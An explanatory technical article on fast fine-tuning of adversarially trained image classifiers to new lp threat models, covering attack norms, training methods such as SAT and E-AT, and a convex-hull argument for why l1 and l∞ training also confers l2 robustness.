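# Fast fine-tuning of adversarially trained models to a new threat model

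## Why does robustness to one kind of attack not carry over to another?

Fast fine-tuning to a new threat model takes an image classifier that already resists one kind of attack and trains it to resist another. The attacks are small, deliberate changes to a picture that make the classifier name the wrong object. Training a network to withstand one kind of change takes a lot of computation, so the technique starts from the already trained network instead of an untrained one. It continues training for a few more epochs (passes over the training images) on a second kind of change, or on both kinds together. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger ones in a thousand classes.

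A model trained to resist one attack usually doesn't resist others, which is why it needs fine-tuning for a new threat model. The reasons begin with how researchers define an attack and train against it.

### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but is misclassified by the network. A defense against such inputs first has to specify which changes an attacker can make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set S of allowed perturbations for every input x, and this set is the threat model.

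For images, S usually contains every perturbation up to a fixed size, which is commonly measured in one of three ways. A colour image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to these numbers, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. All perturbations whose norm is at most a radius ε form a ball, although only the l2 ball is round. With just two numbers to change, the l∞ ball is a square and the l1 ball is a diamond.

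The table gives the radii that Croce and Hein (2022) use in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. The CIFAR-10 values are standard. On ImageNet, only 4/255 was standard, and they chose the other two themselves. A "step" in the table is one of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file.

| Data | Norm | Radius | What the radius permits |
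| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers per image) | l∞ | 8/255 | every number moves by up to 8 steps |
| | l2 | 0.5 | one number moves by half its range, or all move by about 2.3 steps |
| | l1 | 12 | four whole pixels go from black to white, or all numbers move by about 1 step |
| ImageNet (150,528 numbers at 224 × 224 pixels) | l∞ | 4/255 | every number moves by up to 4 steps |
| | l2 | 2 | four numbers cross their whole range, or all move by about 1.3 steps |
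| | l1 | 255 | 85 whole pixels go from black to white, or all numbers move by about 0.4 steps |

Neither the l∞ ball nor the l1 ball contains the other, so a guarantee for one leaves part of the other uncovered. An l∞ attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96, which is eight times the l1 radius of 12. An l1 attacker who changes a single number from 0 to 1 exceeds the l∞ limit almost 32 times over. A typical l∞ perturbation looks like faint noise over the whole image, while a typical l1 perturbation looks like strong dots scattered over an otherwise unchanged image. Croce and Hein (2021) calculate in *Mind the Box* that the most effective single l1 step at radius ε changes on the order of 2ε numbers, or about 24 of the 3,072 at radius 12.

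Attack radii are conventions, and the ranking of defences depends on them. When *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) changed the l2 radius from the reference value on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust models, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places.

### Training against the attacker

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ so that a loss L, which measures how badly the output fits the correct label, becomes small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the aim is to

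minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label and δ the perturbation. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. No formula gives the worst δ for a deep network, so training approximates it with an iterative attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the image, or at a random point inside the ball around it.
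2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each number must move to raise the loss.
3. Take a step in that direction. If the step leaves the ball, go back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then update the weights on the resulting image.

The step an attack takes to change a picture depends on the norm. An l∞ step changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. An l2 step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length. An l1 step changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients. The norm used in adversarial training therefore determines what kind of pictures the network trains on.

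Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the whole network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. Ordinary training needs only one such pair per weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adding k attack steps raises this to k + 1 pairs. In their CIFAR-10 timings, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven attack steps took 5,418, which is about seven times as long and roughly matches the predicted eight.

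Measuring robustness requires stronger attacks than are practical during training. PGD with a badly chosen step size may miss adversarial examples, making the model look safer than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed APGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with a step of twice the radius and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

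They then built AutoAttack by combining two versions of APGD, which use different losses, with two older attacks: FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was almost always lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10%. The l1 version came a year later in *Mind the Box*. Croce and Hein showed that earlier l1 attacks did not properly account for pixel values having to stay between 0 and 1, and that earlier published figures for l1 robustness were too high as a result.

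### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Suppose a classifier faces five test images and three attacks, one per norm. A tick means that it still gives the right label.

| Image | No attack | l∞ | l2 | l1 | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| D | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| E | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

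The first percentage is the clean accuracy, and the next three are robust accuracies, one for each threat model. The model misclassifies image E even without an attack, so E counts as wrong in every column. The last column gives the union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. It cannot exceed the lowest of the single accuracies, and it is lower still when different attacks cause errors on different images, as happens here with B, C and D.

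Averaging the three robust accuracies instead gives 53%, which looks much more reassuring. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define both the average and worst-case measures and consider the worst case more natural for security. That seems right, because an attacker who can choose the norm will use whichever one works on each image.

### How little carries over

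The baseline is a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with 18 layers. After ordinary training, it correctly labels 94.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under any of the three attacks. Croce and Hein (2022) also trained this network from scratch against one norm at a time. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Trained against | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
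| l∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The network trained against l∞ attacks withstands them on almost half the test images, but it withstands l1 attacks on only about one in sixteen. The loss in the other direction is smaller but still large. Training against l1 attacks gives 22.1% accuracy against l∞ attacks, less than half of what direct l∞ training achieves. Both networks keep most of the l2 accuracy that direct l2 training gives, although neither was trained on l2 attacks. So robustness carries over in part to and from l2, which lies between the other two norms, and fails to carry over mainly between l1 and l∞.

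The l2 network has 27.3% and 25.3% robust accuracy against the two norms it was not trained on, but it classifies only 20.9% of images correctly under all three attacks (the union column), because the l∞ and l1 attacks break partly different images. None of the three networks exceeds 22.1% on this measure.

Larger networks trained against l∞ attacks are still vulnerable to l1 attacks. The strongest l∞ model in the same tests, a very large WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images, has a robust accuracy of 65.6% against l∞ attacks and 8.1% against l1 attacks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained against l∞ attacks has 29.8% against l∞ and 0.0% against l1.

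### Why the two extremes conflict

Robustness does not carry over partly because the training objective covers only the loss inside S. This does not fully explain the failure, because networks do generalise beyond their training data in other respects. Tramèr and Boneh offer an explanation using an artificial task that is simple enough for proofs.

The task is to guess a label that is either +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with some fixed probability and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each of which is random noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount η. This shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all of them averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about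 98% of the time.

An l∞ attacker with radius 0.04 can barely change the strong feature, but it can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves their sum by 400 and reverses its sign. An l1 attacker with radius 2 can move the sum by only 2, but it can use that whole radius on the strong feature and turn +1 into −1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands only the l∞ attack, and one that relies on the weak features withstands only the l1 attack. Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't help either. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, at radii 2η for l∞ and 2 for l1, no classifier can get its average error over the two attacks below one half, which is the error of a classifier that always answers +1.

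For photographs, the useful idea is that a feature is robust only to particular kinds of change. Training against l∞ pushes a network towards features that faint, widespread noise cannot shift, but some of those features may depend on a few input values that an l1 attacker can overwrite. The impossibility result itself should not be assumed to hold for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is far simpler than real data, and their own experiments are more encouraging. When they trained networks on whichever attack was strongest for each image, the networks usually had 5–10% additional error compared with specialists for each attack. A single network can therefore have a good deal of both kinds of robustness. Combining two specialists is no substitute, because the ensemble may be robust to neither kind of perturbation.

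### The gap in leaderboard models

A measurement from April 2026 suggests that the problem is general among well-known robust models. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the l∞ leaderboard of RobustBench under several norms. On average, accuracy under a model's worst norm was 23.5 percentage points below its l∞ accuracy, and the mean over norms was 12.3 points below. The weakest norm was consistently l1. (The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the distance between average and worst case, but the results section puts that distance at 11.2.)

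I would treat 23.5 as a low estimate.

The l1 radii ranged only from 1 to 10, and the l1 attack was older than l1-APGD. One of the ten models is the WideResNet-70-16 mentioned above, whose accuracy fell by 57.5 points in Croce and Hein's tests at radius 12. "Worst" here means the lowest accuracy under any single norm, so the union accuracy can only be equal or lower.

Retraining a robust model from scratch for a new attack means incurring the k + 1 factor in compute again. On ImageNet, that once required a cluster; Shafahi and colleagues mention two earlier projects that used 53 and 128 GPUs. Covering several norms from the start takes even more compute because, as Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Robust CurveMoE*, training must then generate attacks under each norm. Even then, the next attack may not be among those included. The old weights are still useful, since the l∞ network above resists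 l2 attacks on 59.7% of images without having trained on any l2 attacks. The practical question is whether a few more epochs on the new attack can add the missing robustness, and how much of the old robustness they destroy.

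## How is a robust model fine-tuned to a new threat, step by step?

Fine-tuning to a new threat model runs the same loop as adversarial training from scratch. Only the starting weights, the attack and the length of the run change. Croce and Hein proceeded as follows in their 2022 experiments:

1. Load the weights of a network that already resists one norm.
2. Take a batch of training images, with the usual random crops and mirror flips.
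3. Choose the attack, or attacks, for this batch.
4. Run the attack against the network in its current state to get a perturbed version of every image in the batch.
5. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
6. Go back to step 2. At set points, divide the learning rate (which scales the weight updates) by ten.
7. Stop after three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one epoch on ImageNet.

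CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 128 takes 391 weight updates, and the whole fine-tuning run takes fewer than 1,200. Croce and Hein's training from scratch takes 80 epochs for the small ResNet-18, or about 31,000 updates.

Nothing in this loop preserves robustness to the old attack. If step 3 always picks the new attack, the network no longer trains on the old one. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) use the name continual robust training for fine-tuning a defended model whenever a new attack appears, and they report that the naive version degrades robustness to earlier attacks. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) fine-tuned an l∞-robust network on l1 attacks, and it lost much of its l∞ robustness within one epoch. The choice of attack in step 3 is therefore the main design decision.

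### Training on several attacks

Researchers had proposed four ways to make this choice before 2022, mostly for training from scratch. In the formulas below, B_p is the ball for norm p.

Tramèr and Boneh introduced MAX and AVG, which both run a complete attack under every norm for every image. MAX then trains on whichever perturbed version has the highest loss:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over p in {1, 2, ∞} of max over δ in B_p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

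AVG trains on all the versions:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ 1/3 × the sum over p in {1, 2, ∞} of max over δ in B_p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Suppose a network has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 on one image under the three attacks. AVG rates this the same as a loss of 1.0 under each attack, while MAX rates it twice as bad. MAX is closer to what union accuracy measures, but it throws away two of the three perturbed images it has paid for. According to Jiang and Singh, worst-case training gives good union accuracy at some cost in clean accuracy, and averaging does the opposite. (Some later papers write AVG without the factor 1/3. Anyone who copies that version triples the gradient, which has much the same effect as tripling the learning rate.)

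Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that separate attacks are short-sighted, since each one searches its own ball and ignores the room that the others add. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single perturbation and can switch norms at every step. It starts at δ = 0 and repeats two operations:

for each p in {1, 2, ∞}: δ_p = P_p( δ + v_p )

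new δ = whichever δ_p gives the highest loss

Here v_p is the steepest uphill step under norm p, and P_p moves the result to the nearest point inside B_p. If the three candidates reach losses of 1.9 for l∞, 1.6 for l2 and 2.1 for l1, the attack keeps the l1 candidate, and the next step may add l∞ noise to it. Every candidate is inside its own ball, so the final perturbation is always permitted. The training objective is the same as for MAX, and only the search for the worst perturbation differs.

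Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% union accuracy for MSD on CIFAR-10, against 40.6% for the simpler combinations. That lead has not held up well. Croce and Hein attacked the published MSD model with APGD and measured 41.4%, and when they trained models from scratch with MAX and MSD, both reached about 44%. MSD's remaining advantage is that it takes less compute than MAX.

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) is cheaper still. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, draw one norm at random for each batch and run only that attack:

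draw p from {1, 2, ∞} with probability 1/3 each, then minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) in the batch of [ max over δ in B_p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For any given weights, the gradient of SAT averaged over the three possible draws equals the gradient of AVG, so SAT is a noisier version of AVG that runs a third of the attacks. The noise seems to do little harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned an l∞-robust CIFAR-10 network against 21 attacks. SAT reached an average robust accuracy of 51.4% and AVG 51.5%, although AVG ran all 21 attacks on every batch.

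The table shows the attack computation for one batch with three norms and ten attack steps, excluding the passes for the weight update.

| Method | Attacks per batch | Forward passes | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAX | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| AVG | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| MSD | 1, with three candidates per step | 30 | 10 |
| SAT | 1 | 10 | 10 |

MSD saves backward passes because all three candidates use the same gradient.

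### E-AT: one attack, drawn according to error

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), also runs one attack per batch and costs about as much as SAT. It never trains on l2, because a network that resists both l1 and l∞ attacks tends to resist l2 attacks of the usual size as well. It also replaces the equal odds of SAT with odds that depend on how badly the network is doing:

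probability of an l1 batch = err_1 / (err_1 + err_∞)

probability of an l∞ batch = err_∞ / (err_1 + err_∞)

err_1 is the share of images in the l1 batches that the network has misclassified so far in the current epoch, and err_∞ is the same for the l∞ batches. Training already computes the network's predictions on these images, so keeping the two running averages requires no extra attacks. Both averages reset at every epoch, which removes errors from an earlier state of the network.

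The rule favours the weaker norm because that norm limits union accuracy. Croce and Hein found that alternating between norms or choosing one by a fair coin toss works well when training from scratch. They argue that training for only one epoch must account for what the network can already do.

Take the l∞-robust ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning it gets about 92% of test images wrong under l1 attacks and 52% under l∞ attacks. The probability of an l1 batch is then 92 / (92 + 52), or about 64%. If these odds held for a whole epoch, about 250 of the 391 batches would use l1, compared with about 130 under SAT. They don't hold, because the l1 error falls as the network learns, while the l∞ error creeps up:

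| l1 error | l∞ error | Share of l1 batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 52% | 64% |
| 80% | 53% | 60% |
| 65% | 55% | 54% |
| 51% | 56% | 48% |

The top and bottom rows use the network's test errors before and after three epochs of E-AT, and the rows between them are made up. E-AT uses training errors, so the actual shares will differ somewhat. By the end, the odds are close to even and lean slightly towards l∞.

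A high l∞ error limits how far the rule favors l1. With an l∞ error of 52%, only 66% of batches would use l1 even if l1 attacks succeeded on every image. The l∞-robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet has no l1 robustness, but its l∞ error is 70%, so only about 59% of its first batches would use l1.

### Adaptive against uniform sampling

Croce and Hein compared the adaptive rule with choosing l1 or l∞ with equal probability. They fine-tuned three ResNet-18 networks for three epochs, each initially robust to a different norm, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The second column below shows the results of applying the E-AT formula to the starting networks' test errors.

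| Starting network | l1 share at the start | Union accuracy, uniform | Union accuracy, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l∞-robust | 64% | 42.2 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| l2-robust | 51% | 38.9 ± 0.8 | 39.4 ± 0.7 |
| l1-robust | 34% | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 40.3 ± 0.3 |

When fine-tuning starts from the l∞ model, as it usually does, the adaptive rule makes no difference. When it starts from the l1 model, the rule gains 0.7 points, which is small but larger than the spread between runs. Croce and Hein suggest that this gain occurs because l∞ is the hardest of the three threat models on CIFAR-10, so a network without l∞ robustness benefits from extra l∞ batches. This would also explain the tie in the first row, where the rule adds l1 batches but the l∞ accuracy of about 44% limits the union. The half-point difference in the middle row is probably noise, since the adaptive odds begin almost even.

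The sampling rule may matter more for larger networks. When Croce and Hein trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch, adaptive sampling reached 46.4% union accuracy and uniform sampling 45.1%. The case for adaptive odds is strongest on ImageNet, where they compared E-AT with SAT. E-AT scored about two points higher, but SAT also uses a third of its batches for l2, so the gap could come from the adaptive odds, from dropping l2, or from both.

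With many attacks, the choice of rule again has little effect. In the 21-attack experiment, Wang and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 51.5% for E-AT, 51.4% for SAT, and 51.8% for their own sampling method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS). Each figure varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. E-AT's clean accuracy was about one point lower than SAT's, which they attribute to E-AT's preference for strong attacks. A high error can mean that the network hasn't yet learned to resist an attack, or that the attack is too strong for it to learn much, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. For adding l1 robustness to an l∞-robust network, a fair coin toss is a reasonable default.

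### Settings

Croce and Hein used these settings for fine-tuning:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256, or 192 where memory was short |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 or 0.05 | 0.01 (0.0005 for XCiT-S, a vision transformer) |
| Learning rate divided by ten | after each epoch | after each third of the epoch |
| Attack steps, l∞ | 10 | 5 |
| Attack steps, l1 | 10 | 15 |

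On CIFAR-10 they tried both starting rates and kept the better one, which was 0.05 for the smaller networks. They also start training the ResNet-18 from scratch at that rate, so the first epoch of fine-tuning takes large steps. The two cuts then lower the rate to 0.0005 for the last epoch. Wang and colleagues kept a constant rate of 0.1 for ten epochs. Their accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fluctuated widely for the first six epochs and settled only around the tenth. Wang and colleagues were training against far more attacks, so the comparison is loose, but the cuts in the learning rate are probably part of why three epochs can be enough.

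Some of the strongest CIFAR-10 models had been trained on images beyond the standard set. For these, Croce and Hein filled half of each batch from a pool of 500,000 extra images and counted an epoch as one pass through the standard 50,000. Three epochs therefore use at most 150,000 extra images and take twice as many weight updates as they would without them.

The attacks in step 4 differed between methods. SAT and E-AT trained with APGD. MAX, AVG and MSD used ordinary PGD for l∞ and l2, and for l1 they used SLIDE, an older attack by Tramèr and Boneh that changes a fixed share of the pixel values at each step. Any difference between E-AT and these three methods could therefore be partly due to the attack, not just to how they combine norms.

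Step 5 updates every weight, which may be more than robustness requires. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then trained only the top 5% of the weights they searched and froze the rest. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, this beat full fine-tuning against all four attacks they tested. The method saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of passes through the network, since the backward pass still computes every gradient. They started from non-robust networks and trained for 40 epochs against l∞ alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing most weights would preserve a robust model's existing robustness when it is fine-tuned to a new norm.

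### Why l1 attacks need more steps

Unlike an l∞ attack, an l1 attack must find the few values worth changing. If pixel values were unbounded, the steepest l1 step would use the whole radius on the value with the largest gradient. Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the best step pushes that value to its limit, then moves to the next largest gradient, and continues until the radius runs out. *Mind the Box* estimates that this changes roughly 2ε values, or about 510 of the 150,528 values on ImageNet. But the gradient applies only to the current image, so the ranking of values can change after every large step.

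The l1 version of APGD, which Croce and Hein designed for this problem, changes many values at first and fewer later. In training, its first step changes the 5% of values with the largest gradients, which is about 7,500 on ImageNet and 150 on CIFAR-10. To set how many values a later step changes, the attack counts the values that differ from the original image in the best perturbation so far and divides that count by 1.5. While the result keeps shrinking, the attack takes steps as long as the full radius, and it shortens them when the result stalls.

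By a rough calculation, five steps would be too few on ImageNet, because going from 7,500 values to 510 would take seven adjustments if each one reduced the number by the full factor of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, going from 150 to 24 would take five adjustments, which fits within ten steps.

Saving computation on the l1 attack can ruin the training. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on l1 attacks with ordinary PGD, and its robust accuracy at radius 12 was below 8%. Croce and Hein saw similar failures, where training seemed to work but the finished network was not robust. They suspect that ordinary l1 PGD always changes about the same number of input values, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that kind, but they have no final explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 with ten steps of l1-APGD instead, and it kept about 60% accuracy under l1 attacks at the same radius.

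## Why can training on l1 and l∞ also protect against l2?

The argument for leaving l2 attacks out of E-AT is geometric. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, asked how much l2 protection is guaranteed when a classifier is correct everywhere in both the l1 ball and the l∞ ball around an image. At the standard CIFAR-10 radii, the guaranteed l2 radius is about 0.22 for an arbitrary classifier, less than half the target of 0.5, and about 0.61 for a linear classifier.

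### What the two balls cover by themselves

Let d be the number of values in an image. The problem is only interesting if neither ball contains the other, which means that ε1 must lie between ε∞ and d × ε∞. The union of the two balls then holds every perturbation that is small in at least one of the two norms. To escape it, an l2 attacker needs a perturbation that is slightly too large in both. The shortest one has the l2 length

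sqrt( ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

which is also the radius of the largest l2 ball that fits inside the union.

This perturbation has to move one value by ε∞, or it would stay inside the l∞ ball. To leave the l1 ball as well, its other changes must add up to ε1 − ε∞, and they add the least l2 length when all the other values share them equally. On CIFAR-10, one value moves by 8 brightness steps and the other 3,071 move by about one step each, which gives an l2 length of 0.218. In 2022, Croce and Hein used a slightly simpler expression that gives an upper bound of 0.2188. On ImageNet, where many more values share the change, the same formula gives 0.66, against a target of 2.

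Real l2 attacks can produce perturbations outside both the l1 and l∞ balls. Croce and Hein attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at smaller radii of 2 for l1, 0.1 for l2 and 2/255 for l∞. Of the l2 perturbations they found, 16% were also in the l∞ ball and none were in the l1 ball, so 84% were outside both.

### Why a linear classifier covers more

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The boundary between its two answers is therefore flat. It is a straight line if there are two input values and a plane if there are three. Everything on one side of the boundary is called a half-space.

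Suppose both balls lie entirely in the correct half-space. Pick a point a in the l1 ball and a point b in the l∞ ball, and draw a straight line from one to the other. Every point on that line is also in the correct half-space. In symbols, if s is the classifier's score, positive for the correct answer, and t is between 0 and 1, then

s( t·a + (1 − t)·b ) = t·s(a) + (1 − t)·s(b)

and a weighted average of two positive numbers is positive. The points that such lines reach form the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the correct class against each of its rivals.

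An example with two input values shows how much this adds. Take ε∞ = 1 and ε1 = 1.5. The l∞ ball is a square with a corner at (1, 1), and the l1 ball is a diamond with a tip at (1.5, 0), which sticks out through the side of the square. The notch between the tip and the corner is deepest at (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 from the centre, so a centred circle inside the union can have a radius of at most 1.12. The convex hull fills the notch with a straight edge from tip to corner, which raises that limit to 1.34. A curved decision boundary could dip into the notch and misclassify (1.15, 0.55), a point in neither ball, while a straight boundary that misclassified this point would also cut off the tip or the corner.

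### The hull formula

For a linear classifier, the guaranteed l2 radius is that of the largest l2 ball inside the hull:

ε2 = ε1 / sqrt( ε1/ε∞ − α + α² )

Here α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. It has little effect on the result, and without it the formula simplifies to sqrt(ε1 × ε∞).

This shorter version has a short proof. Let w be the classifier's weights and m its score on a correctly classified image. An l1 attacker does best by spending the whole radius on the largest weight, which lowers the score by ε1 × max|w|. An l∞ attacker moves every value and lowers it by ε∞ × sum|w|. If neither attacker can bring the score down to zero, then max|w| is below m/ε1 and sum|w| is below m/ε∞. An l2 attacker lowers the score by ε2 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and that sum has a limit:

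sum of w² ≤ max|w| × sum|w| < m² / (ε1 × ε∞)

An l2 attacker with radius sqrt(ε1 × ε∞) therefore can't bring the score down to zero either. Robustness to l1 attacks limits the largest weight and robustness to l∞ attacks limits the total weight, and together they limit how much an l2 attacker can change the score. The full proof by Croce and Hein works through the faces of the hull, gives the exact radius and covers every norm between l1 and l∞.

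For CIFAR-10, ε1/ε∞ is 12 / (8/255) = 382.5, so α is 0.5:

12 / sqrt(382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 12 / 19.55 ≈ 0.614

Croce and Hein print 0.6178, which looks like a small slip. Both values are comfortably above 0.5. For ImageNet, the ratio is 16,256.25 and α is 0.25:

255 / sqrt(16,256.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625) = 255 / 127.5 ≈ 2.00

| | Largest l2 ball in the union | Largest l2 ball in the hull | l2 target |
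| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.218 | 0.614 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.66 | 2.00 | 2 |

ImageNet only just meets the target. This is probably deliberate, since Croce and Hein chose the l1 and l2 radii for ImageNet themselves and had already used the hull formula in 2019 to set l1 radii.

The formula for the hull radius doesn't include the image size. On CIFAR-10, the nearest point on the edge of the hull moves 382 values by about 8 brightness steps and one more by about 4, which reaches the l1 and l∞ limits at the same time. Extra pixels wouldn't help an attacker leave the hull, but they do help one who only has to leave the union, so the hull's advantage over the union can grow with the image. The hull radius is at most about 3.8 times the union radius for 784 values and 5.3 times for 3,072, and it is 2.8 times at the standard CIFAR-10 radii.

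### Where the proof stops

The hull result is a conjecture for neural networks because they are not linear. It is plausible because many networks are linear in pieces. A network built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. If the region around an image contains both balls, the result holds exactly for that image.

Getting regions of that size takes special training. Croce and Hein's 2019 method, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty whenever a region boundary or a decision boundary is too close to a training image in l1 or l∞ distance. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network this way and certified that 46.4% of test images were safe from every l2 perturbation up to 0.1, although the penalty never used l2 distances. The clean accuracy was only 53.0%, and the three radii were between a sixth and a quarter of the standard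 ones. No comparable proof exists for the fine-tuned networks of 2022. The ResNet-18 in those comparisons isn't even piecewise linear, because it uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

The conjecture is false for some non-linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh considered an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using 30% of the l1 radius and 70% of the l∞ radius on the same image. Such an attacker can reach every point of the convex hull. In their artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones, they found settings where a non-linear classifier can withstand the l1 and l∞ attacks separately but no classifier can withstand the split attack.

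The real network they tested behaved more like a linear one. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with MAX against l1 and l∞, and it classified 61.1% of images correctly under the worse of the two attacks and 58.0% under the split attack. They count this as agreement with the linear theory, and it is close, although the split attack still lowered accuracy by about three points. When they mixed l∞ noise with small rotations and shifts, for which the theory predicts a stronger attack, accuracy fell by almost ten points, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

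### Tests on networks

Croce and Hein looked for signs of the same effect in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They began with MAX and MSD, which can choose among all three norms. During training, both methods picked l∞ most often, l1 three to four times less often, and l2 almost never. A network trained with MAX has therefore had hardly any l2 training.

The table shows how well networks trained from scratch resist l2 attacks at radius 0.5, averaged over three runs.

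| Training method | Use of l2 attacks in training | l2 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l2 only | every batch | 68.7 |
| AVG | every batch, alongside l1 and l∞ | 68.4 |
| SAT | a third of the batches | 68.0 |
| E-AT | none | 66.4 |
| MAX | almost never chosen | 66.0 |
| l1 only | none | 64.9 |
| l∞ only | none | 59.7 |

E-AT comes within 2.3 points of the l2 specialist. When both methods fine-tune the same l∞-robust network for three epochs, E-AT and SAT score almost the same, at 68.1% and 68.0%. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT on an l∞-robust ResNet-50 gives 41.1% l2 accuracy, compared with 38.8% for SAT, even though the hull formula leaves no margin there.

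Accuracy at one radius could match by chance, so Croce and Hein also used the FAB attack to plot l2 accuracy against perturbation size. The E-AT curve stays close to those for the l2 specialist and the methods that include l2 attacks, and E-AT's accuracy does not collapse at perturbation sizes around 0.6, the limit given by the formula.

These results show that l2 training is unnecessary at this radius, but they are weaker evidence that the hull is the reason. A network trained on l1 alone already gets 64.9%, even though the largest l2 ball inside the l1 ball has a radius of only 0.22. Networks evidently resist many perturbations well outside the ball they trained on, even without training on a second norm.

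A better test is to change the two radii while keeping their product fixed. The hull formula then predicts the same l2 robustness for every pair, while the union formula predicts large differences. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the l∞-robust ResNet-18 for three epochs with several such pairs, from 16/255 for l∞ and 6 for l1 to 4/255 and 24. Across these pairs, the l2 radius that the union alone guarantees rises from about 0.13 to 0.44, but the measured l2 curves were nearly the same, apart from small drops that Croce and Hein attribute to lower clean accuracy. This is the best evidence that the hull formula is a useful guide for deep networks. It isn't conclusive, because every run started from the same robust network and three epochs may be too few to erase the robustness it already had.

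### When l2 has to stay in

Croce and Hein recommend leaving l2 out of training only if the hull radius is larger than the l2 target. This condition isn't met for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at its usual radii of 0.3 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1, because the formula gives a hull radius of about 1.7.

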